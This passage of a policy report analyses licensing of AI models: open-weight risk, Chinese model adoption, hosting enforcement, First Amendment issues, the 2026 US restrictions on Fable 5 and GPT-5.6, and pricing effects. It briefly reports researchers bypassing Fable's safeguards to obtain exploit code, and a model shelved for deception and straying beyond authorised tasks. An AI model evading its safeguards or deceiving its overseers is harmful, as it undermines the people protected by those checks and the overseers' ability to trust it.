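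An invented example shows how much the test can change a decision. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and 50 of them would succeed with help from a new open-weight model. The risk the model adds depends on what the attackers could use instead.

| What attackers can already use | Successes without the new model | Successes it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and search engines | 10 | 40 |
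| An older open-weight model | 30 | 20 |
| A foreign open-weight model of almost equal ability | 49 | 1 |

A regulator that looked only at the total, which is 50 successful attacks in every case, might refuse the model each time. In the last case, refusal would prevent one attack a year and deny the model to every legitimate user.

The harm from a release also depends on how soon attackers could get an equivalent model elsewhere. If they have only textbooks today but a rival will publish an equivalent model in six months, releasing the new one now adds about 20 successful attacks, half the 40 it would add over a full year. The release can't be undone, but its main effect is to bring the danger forward. A delay would therefore help most if defenders used the time, for example to fix software flaws.

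The Biden administration wrote this reasoning into its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. As an article in Lawfare recounts, the rule put the weights of the most advanced models on the US export control list. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares the exemption for published weights to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, so it provides almost no evidence of how such a test works in practice.

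The test could also suffer from the predicate creep seen in the FDA's 510(k) route, where each new device is compared with one already cleared. If a regulator approved any model that raised the number of successful attacks by no more than 5 per cent over the last approved model, fifteen approvals in a row could more than double that number. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline would prevent this drift. But the baseline would not bind foreign developers, and once their models had passed it, the regulator would be refusing American models that added no further risk.

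Evidence since 2025 suggests that attackers often do have alternatives. OpenAI found that its deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss added, at most, a little ability in biology beyond other open-weight models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptical observers rated Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, released in July 2026, close to the leading models. Releases like these make it hard to justify holding back an equally capable American open model.

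But Zhipu's model strengthens the case for reviewing whichever open model is first to reach a new level of danger, since the first one adds the most risk. A regulator that combined the two arguments would concentrate on models well ahead of anything already published, which few universities or volunteers make. The medical group might only have to show, using standard benchmarks, that its model was no better at dangerous tasks than those already available.

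Some supporters of open weights reject review altogether. In *An open letter to Dario*, addressed to Anthropic's chief executive, Gold (2026) argues that evaluators and compute thresholds will lead to regulatory capture. Gold wants a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. This would give small developers excellent models to build on, if the leading companies still had a reason to train them. It would also make every mistaken release permanent, so it is a poor substitute for a safety review.

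### Would users switch to Chinese models?

An approval rule can reduce the danger from open models only if people do not download unapproved ones from elsewhere. The November 2026 report from the House committees suggests that many American businesses could turn to Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had spent seven months investigating how American companies use them. They concluded that the models were already widely used across the economy and that much of this use was hard to track. They attributed the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance near the frontier, and found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that matched them on price and performance.

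The chairs' three examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops Cursor. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. According to the chairs' report, as relayed in the news site Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States for an assistant that handled about 80,000 interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

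The chairs fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of network equipment. American carriers bought their equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model may be harder to remove, because a company can adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product. The chairs recommend building American alternatives and keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

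Three companies can show that substitution is possible, but not how common it is. Download figures are broader evidence, and an article in Just Security reports that China has passed the United States in both monthly and total downloads of models from Hugging Face. But one company's automated systems can download the same model thousands of times, so downloads are only a rough measure of how much models are used.

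Whether an approval rule would reduce the use of open models or only of American ones depends on whom it covered.

| Who would need approval | Effect on American open models | Effect on Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers based in the United States | Fewer or later releases | None directly, and demand might rise |
| Anyone who publishes or hosts a model for American users | Fewer or later releases | Legal hosting would end unless someone applied |
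| Businesses that use models in sensitive sectors | Little effect outside those sectors | Little effect outside those sectors |

If the rule covered only American developers, it would probably reduce the use of American open models and increase the use of Chinese ones. Companies like Airbnb could switch to the Chinese models without paying the developer or sending data to China. A committee aide raised a similar worry in a news story carried by Slashdot, asking whether American firms would have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

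A rule that also covered hosts would treat the two countries' models more equally, but someone would still have to apply for approval. A Chinese developer that earns nothing from its American users may not bother. But the chairs say that state investment funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses, so some might pay for approval to keep their American users. A Chinese company would then be better able than an American university to publish an approved open model in the United States. A large American user or host might also pay for the approval of a model it relied on, and smaller firms could then use the same approved version without paying.

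The chairs' objections to Chinese models mostly concern dependence on China and the influence of its government, so approval would not settle them. The chairs could still want to remove a Chinese model that passed every test for cyber and biological risk.

When the US government restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, other companies advertised substitutes. According to another article in Lawfare, the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The American contractor Palantir urged customers to use open weights to control their own fate. These statements show that sellers expected customers to switch, but they don't show how many did.

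Chinese models may not remain such an easy alternative. The chairs note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. American firms could keep running weights they had already downloaded, but these would gradually become outdated. Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An approval rule that made American open models more expensive to publish would work against the bill's aim.

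### Enforcement at hosting sites

A regulator could monitor the platforms where people find and run models, even though it could not monitor everyone who fine-tunes one. It might require Hugging Face to list only models with an approval number, and cloud companies to check that number before serving a model to customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

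According to an article in Lawfare, the Trump administration was weighing an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, as well as trade restrictions on Moonshot. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models. Many of the signatories would lose business under such limits, but liability would still give hosts good reason to be cautious. A host could not afford to investigate every small model, so it might remove the university group's model along with the stranger's.

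Hosts would also need a way to recognise models. The simplest method is to compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and compare it with the hashes of approved or banned files. But changing a single weight produces a different hash. A host could instead compare the weights themselves, because a lightly fine-tuned model usually remains very similar to its parent. This would not work for a new model trained on a banned model's outputs, since the two need not have similar weights.

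People can also distribute weights without a hosting site. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Later that year the French company Mistral released models by posting file-sharing links on social media. The LLaMA leak also shows a risk of staged release, because limiting weights to vetted recipients works only as long as none of them shares a copy.

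How far a rule for cloud companies could limit the use of an open model depends more on the model's size than on its licence. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at the same precision, and running it at a useful speed requires expensive servers that most people have to rent. The rule could therefore limit the use of the largest open models, which are usually the most capable, but it would do little about small ones or about a foreign government with its own data centre.

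A hosting rule would also affect law-abiding users most. Airbnb would stop using an unapproved model if its cloud supplier removed it, but a criminal could rent servers abroad. As with unauthorised e-cigarettes, the legal market could shrink while the product remained easy to get. The rule would still have some value if it kept dangerous models away from careless users or made attackers spend more time and money.

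### Would a licence to publish weights restrict speech?

An American approval rule for open weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Critics would call it a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional because they stop people from hearing something before a judge has found it unlawful. A rule for models served through an API could face a similar challenge, but publishing a file looks much more like publishing a book than providing an API does.

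The leading precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government said he needed an export licence. A district court agreed with Bernstein that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected speech. In 1999 an appeals court panel reached a similar conclusion, but its ruling did not cover object code, the version that a machine runs. The court later withdrew the opinion, and the case ended without a binding answer.

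*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights resemble object code because they function mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher (2025) agree in *Governing AI R&D*, noting that engineers discuss training algorithms with one another but don't use weights to express ideas. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms and the text that people produce with a model, but not the weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict weights for what they do, such as making an attack possible, regardless of what they express.

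On the other side, Paradis argued in a 2024 Lawfare article that language models are models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the protection covers what models produce. The Abundance Institute, in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) both told NTIA that the First Amendment limits what the government can do about open models.

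The comparison with object code seems stronger for the weights themselves. Still, a rule that stopped the university group from publishing its model would also limit what other researchers could study and what people could write with it, and a court might take that into account. Existing export rules already accommodate this concern by exempting software that its makers have distributed widely. According to an article in Harvard Law Review, the exemption reflects a First Amendment value, free access to information.

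Even if weights are speech, courts might uphold licensing. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as an order not to publish research, from an administrative one, in which an agency reviews releases under set procedures. They expect courts to allow the administrative kind. They favour restricting dangerous models, which may make them optimistic, but they also identify serious obstacles. Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts now expect clear authority for rules of great economic importance. Ordinary rulemaking may also be too slow for AI. Thorlin (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government few ways to regulate open-weight models.

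In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that lawmakers should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. The system would then be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech.

Older cases show what such protections can require. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film-licensing board, the Supreme Court set three conditions. The board had to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, the courts had to decide promptly, and the board, not the exhibitor, had to prove that the law did not protect the film.

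The last condition would conflict with the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal if it were applied to open weights, because the proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the *Freedman* conditions, a regulator that was unsure would have to let the university group publish. A fixed deadline would also keep the group from waiting indefinitely, though the group might still need a lawyer if the regulator went to court.

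A court might require fewer procedural safeguards if it decided that the rule regulated what weights do, not what they express. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require the *Freedman* procedures for a park permit rule that applied regardless of what people planned to say. It did require standards clear enough to guide officials and let a judge review their decisions. An AI regulator would struggle to meet even that requirement now, because there is no agreement on how much added risk should be enough to refuse a model.

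## What happened to access when the US government held back models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two new models and asked OpenAI to delay a third. The public waited less than three weeks for the models intended for public release, while a few government-approved organisations got some of them sooner. The United States has no law that sets up FDA-style approval for AI, and officials acted without published standards. Still, this is the closest real case so far of a government deciding when people may use a leading model.

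### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic had already begun to limit access voluntarily. In April it gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to only a handful of partners in Project Glasswing, a cyber defence programme, as CNBC reports in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). OpenAI likewise offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, in a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure, according to Neowin.

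Mythos's abilities also worried the White House. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, with the help of a classified test of their cyber abilities.

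The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long everyone else might wait after that. Its disclaimer about licensing establishes only that nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence. Officials could still look for the power in another law, and they did so ten days later.

### The removal and return of Fable

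Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He gave no basis for the restriction in the letter and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026).

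The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone, and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Customers could still use its older models.

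The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. If so, Fable added almost no risk and the shutdown protected almost nobody.

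But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government has not published a competing analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that officials had relied on their own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The administration also believed that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

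The legal basis was new. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also held that using software remotely was not an export. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to every foreigner.

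On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

The model came back with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Those requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead, so the product is slightly less useful than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a large amount of computing power for government research.

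### The delay to GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, the first such request to an American developer before a model's launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model's abilities were close to those of Mythos.

The limited preview began on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government customers' names and officials gave feedback on them. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to making such a process permanent because the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners".

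The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the government had cleared a broad launch, which followed the next day. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reported that Sam Altman mentioned the "many changes" without describing them. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the review made the model safer.

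### Who waited, and who did not

| Model | Length of the restriction | Who could use it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July | No customers |
| Mythos 5 | 14 days for approved organisations, longer for some other partners | Nobody at first, then the organisations on Lutnick's list |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July | Partners that officials had cleared |

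These waits were short. If a model earns money steadily for 12 months, losing 13 to 19 days cuts its earnings by about 4 to 5 per cent. Users also had good substitutes. A Fable customer could go back to Opus 4.8, so most people lost only the difference between the two models.

Large American organisations fared best. Reddie (2026) writes that the government first restored Mythos 5 to major US companies and government agencies, which Anthropic described as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says roughly 100 organisations were approved. Officials have not published the criteria for approval, and De Mooy expects that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never be able to negotiate it. The June order did direct officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities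 get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. That would benefit small users if it happened, but only those who run essential services.

The best-documented small firm is Legion, a San Jose start-up that makes software for lawyers. It sued the government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and called the model integral to its platform. Legion also said that each day without Fable eroded its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. That claim is hard to accept in full, since Fable had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable. But Legion employs developers in Canada, so it would have lost part of its access even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving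 Americans.

A rule based on nationality is also harder for a small business to follow. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that companies might have to stop foreign staff from using such a model even indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. A bank can give that job to its compliance department, but a start-up with ten employees might avoid the model instead.

Most foreign users got Fable back on the same day as Americans, because Anthropic had cut off both. Foreign cyber defenders waited longer. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its international partners' access to Mythos 5, even though Lutnick had withdrawn the legal restriction. OpenAI began extending the GPT-5.6 preview to other countries only around 8 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

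The effect on researchers is less clear. A university laboratory would not normally be on a list of organisations that run critical infrastructure, though it could still study older models and open-weight ones. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, researchers without access to a new model could not read CAISI's assessment of it either.

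### The framework that nobody published

The restrictions ended in early July, but the government kept developing its role. CNBC reported that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future limited releases. A White House official denied that the government approved releases at all.

The White House said on 3 August that the framework required by the June order was complete. It refused to disclose the contents or who had seen them, writes Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The next day officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. Most of what is known comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

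- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models, and nothing in it restricts them once their developers have released them.
- During the 30-day review, the model sits in a high-security environment and even the developer's own staff have limited access to it.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

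Many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. That spares small developers the cost of review, but not all of them welcome it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to, and that some small developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Websites reacted similarly to the EU's data protection law, keeping the largest vendors and dropping smaller ones.

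Keeping the framework secret makes this worse for small developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. A large developer can therefore design its next model with the rules in mind, while a start-up trying to catch up has to guess what they are.

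The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether American companies could share them with foreign governments. The White House has also declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit by the Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were on sale by early September, but it is hard to say how the review affected their timing without knowing the rules.

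### How the episode compares with FDA approval

The table compares the FDA's review of new drugs with what the government did to Fable and GPT-5.6.

| | FDA drug approval | AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Law, regulations and guidance describe the evidence a company needs | None, and the test for covered models is classified |
| Burden of proof | The company must show that its drug is safe and effective before it can sell it | Officials acted first, and the developers then had to satisfy them without a stated standard |
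| Deadline | The FDA aims to finish its review in six to ten months | Up to 30 days under the voluntary order, none for the export controls |
| Reasons | The FDA tells the company in writing what is wrong with its application | Lutnick gave Anthropic no specific reason in the letter of 12 June |
| Appeal | The company can use the agency's dispute process, ask for a hearing and go to court | The June order offers no appeal, so a developer would have to sue under other laws |

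The improvised process was much faster than the FDA's but harder to plan around. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, who would make that decision, and whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard. A drug company would know the answers to most of these questions before applying to the FDA.

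Fable's removal was closer to a recall than to a refusal of approval, but the FDA's procedures would have been stricter. The government can suspend a drug's approval immediately if it finds an imminent hazard to public health, but it must then promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing. Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that no such review was required.

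FDA approval also gives a company some assurance that its product can stay on the market. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the government still forced Fable off the market three days after release. Officials could still have recalled Fable if they had approved it, but they would have had to say what had changed since the approval.

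De Mooy proposes letting a developer release its model if the government has not reached a decision by the end of the review period, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. American drug law had a similar rule until 1962, when Congress removed it. The proposal would protect a small developer from waiting indefinitely, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the agency had too few staff to finish in time.

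### Did the government create a licensing system?

Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that the government controls releases as if developers needed a licence, although no law requires one. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy organisation, makes this case most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did, because the government was deciding what standards a model had to meet, who got it early and when the public could have it. It also sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

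People with different politics have made much the same criticism. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, thought the result would be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach. These critics disagree about how much regulation AI needs, so partisanship is unlikely to explain their agreement.

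When Axios reported that OpenAI had government permission to release a model, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing, although the order states only that it does not authorise such licensing.

This account fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable. No law made OpenAI wait, and a source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. But Anthropic faced a formal licence requirement backed by penalties. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In July Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools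 at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order. A developer can still refuse to cooperate after hearing this, but it would be taking a serious risk. "De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of how the government treated the two leading developers that summer, even if it is too early to apply it to the whole industry.

Many of the critics want review to continue under a law. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but asks Congress to make that power subject to disclosure and judicial review. Its main worry is that under secret rules the administration could punish a company it disliked or help one it preferred. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency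 to review models.

Anthropic's position is similar. On the day it lost Fable, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Google has proposed an independent body to verify voluntary safety audits, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai.

### What developers would have held back anyway

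Some of the limits on access in 2026 did not come from the government. Anthropic never planned to offer Mythos 5 to the public. The public also waited about nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview in early April and the release of Fable, the first model of that class with safeguards for general use. That wait was more than three times as long as the later shutdown.

In September, OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on its own judgement. It had planned to release the model in October, but the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). The tests reportedly found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

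The government seems to have caused most of the 13-day wait for GPT-5.6. Altman wrote on the day of the preview that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. But OpenAI also said it was phasing the release partly because it was uncertain about the model's abilities, and its testers were still looking for weaknesses, so a few problems might have delayed the launch anyway. The government's role is clearest with Fable, because customers were already using it and Anthropic objected to the order.

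Voluntary restraint weakens the argument that review would keep people from using models they would otherwise have had immediately. If a developer would have held a model back for two months anyway, a 30-day review during that time might add no delay. Review would add the most delay for developers that are confident in their safeguards or test less. But users can't count on voluntary restraint, since a developer that fears losing customers to a rival may release its model sooner.

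### How much this says about a statutory system

The episode offers better evidence about small customers than about small developers, because the government held back models from two of the richest AI companies and no start-up had to apply. Still, the two companies' work for the government gives some idea of the burden. Anthropic promised dedicated teams and computing power, and OpenAI stationed experts in Washington. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time on automated attacks against its own safeguards. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, roughly The Future Society's estimate for a whole EU compliance process. OpenAI might have run those tests without being asked, but a small developer would struggle to match them if it had to.

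The speed of the 2026 reviews would be hard to repeat. Cabinet secretaries took part in the talks, and officials dealt with only two companies. A regulator with 20 applications and a normal budget could not give each one that much attention. A law might make decisions more predictable but slower.

The restrictions lasted two or three weeks, so prices and market shares would not have had time to respond. The effect on safety is also unknown, because neither the government nor the developers published enough to show whether the delays prevented any attacks. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the risk from Fable was small, but it doesn't show what a competent regulator would have found in GPT-5.6.

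The selection of trusted partners is the part most likely to carry over into a statutory system, since the Ada Lovelace Institute and others also recommend staged release. A law could require published criteria and a right to apply. But if the criteria favoured organisations with the most infrastructure to defend, large organisations would still have an advantage, and a small security firm or a hospital abroad could meet every procedural requirement and still get access last.

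## How would approval affect prices and who shares in the benefits?

The restrictions of 2026 ended too soon to affect prices. A permanent approval system could raise them, mainly by leaving fewer sellers and by delaying the cheaper models that keep replacing older ones. The effect on a particular user would depend heavily on whether cheap open-weight models remained available. Hospitals, schools and companies that do not yet trust AI might start using it if models were approved, but many organisations hold back for other reasons.

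### From compliance cost to price

Businesses usually pay for a model by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. Each extra request uses computing power but does not require another safety review. A one-off compliance cost therefore gives a developer little reason to raise its price. If a higher price would have earned more money, the developer could have charged it before the review.

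The review can still raise prices by driving rivals out. Suppose five firms sell equally good models and do not collude. Each firm decides how much to sell, and the price settles at the level where buyers take it all. Serving a million tokens costs a firm $1. Buyers would use nothing at $10 per million tokens, and they use 10 trillion more tokens a year for every dollar the price falls below that. Economists call this Cournot competition, and with *n* sellers it gives

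**price = (10 + n × running cost) / (n + 1)**

Each firm also spends $20 million a year on training and staff. The market can support five firms with those costs, but not six. If approval adds $15 million a year to each firm's fixed costs, it can support only three.

| | Before approval | After approval | After approval, with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Running cost per million tokens | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.20 |
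| Price per million tokens | $2.50 | $3.25 | $3.40 |
| Tokens sold per year | 75 trillion | 67.5 trillion | 66 trillion |
| Each seller's profit before fixed costs | $22.5 million | $50.6 million | $48.4 million |
| Each seller's fixed costs | $20 million | $35 million | $35 million |

The price rises by 30 per cent, although serving a request costs no more than before. Users lose about $53 million a year in consumer surplus, and the remaining sellers' combined profit rises from $12.5 million to about $47 million, even after they pay for approval.

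A smaller compliance cost might have no effect on the price. At $2 million a year, all five firms would stay and the price would remain $2.50. At $10 million, one would leave and the price would rise to $2.80.

The last column adds a continuing duty, such as monitoring every conversation for misuse, that costs 20 cents per million tokens. Because this cost grows with use, the three sellers pass 15 of the 20 cents on to buyers.

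The 30 per cent rise depends on the assumptions. If an equally good open-weight model were on sale for $2, none of the three firms could charge more than that. If the firms competed only on price, even three of them would push the price down towards $1, but they could not then cover their fixed costs.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, use a different pricing model. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can buy access to most models. Leaving out a term for how much each customer uses, a seller's margin as a share of its price is

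**margin = 1 / (λ × (1 − S))**

where S is the seller's market share and λ measures how strongly buyers react to price. Going from five equal sellers to three raises the price by 7 per cent if λ is 5, by 17 per cent if it is 3, and by 50 per cent if it is 2. The data do not settle which value is right. Zhang and colleagues estimate λ at about 0.7, which is too low to fit their own pricing formula, and they warn that hidden differences in quality may bias the estimate. Losing sellers would probably raise prices, but nobody can yet say by how much.

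### How fast prices fall

Any such increase would come in a market where prices have been falling quickly. The median price of a model fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had since fallen about a thousandfold. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of ability has recently fallen by 71 per cent a year, which halves it in less than seven months.

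Developers rarely cut the price of a model that is already on sale. Zhang and colleagues found that only 3.5 per cent of paid models changed price in a typical week, and that the prices of heavily used models rose as often as they fell. The price of a given ability falls because new models offer more for the same money. Approval could therefore slow the fall even if no developer raised a price. In Zhang and colleagues' economic model, developers release new versions less often and in larger steps when the fixed cost per release, including evaluation and safety work, is higher.

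Delay would also raise the price users pay. If every new model arrived 90 days late, users would always be paying the price of 90 days earlier. With prices falling 71 per cent a year, they would pay about 36 per cent more for the same ability. A 30-day delay would cost them about 11 per cent more. The difference would not keep growing unless approval also slowed development. Still, a 90-day delay could cost users about as much as the loss of two sellers in the first example. The extra cost would be lower if the smaller, cheaper models were exempt.

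Most users would probably notice worse service for their money before they noticed a higher bill. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token had stayed roughly constant, because buyers moved to better models as prices fell. Zhang and colleagues, whose data run later, found that it fell by 17 per cent a year. On either finding, buyers have received much of the benefit of falling prices in the form of better models, and a delay would postpone the next improvement.

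### The price of open and closed models

Open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured ability, according to Demirer and colleagues. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared GPT-5 with a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 4 on 30 tasks that required using software tools. Each model completed about 60 per cent of the tasks. A completed task cost 3.3 cents with GPT-5 and 0.2 cents with Gemma on a desktop computer. When Gemma ran on rented cloud hardware, GPT-5 cost only about three times as much.

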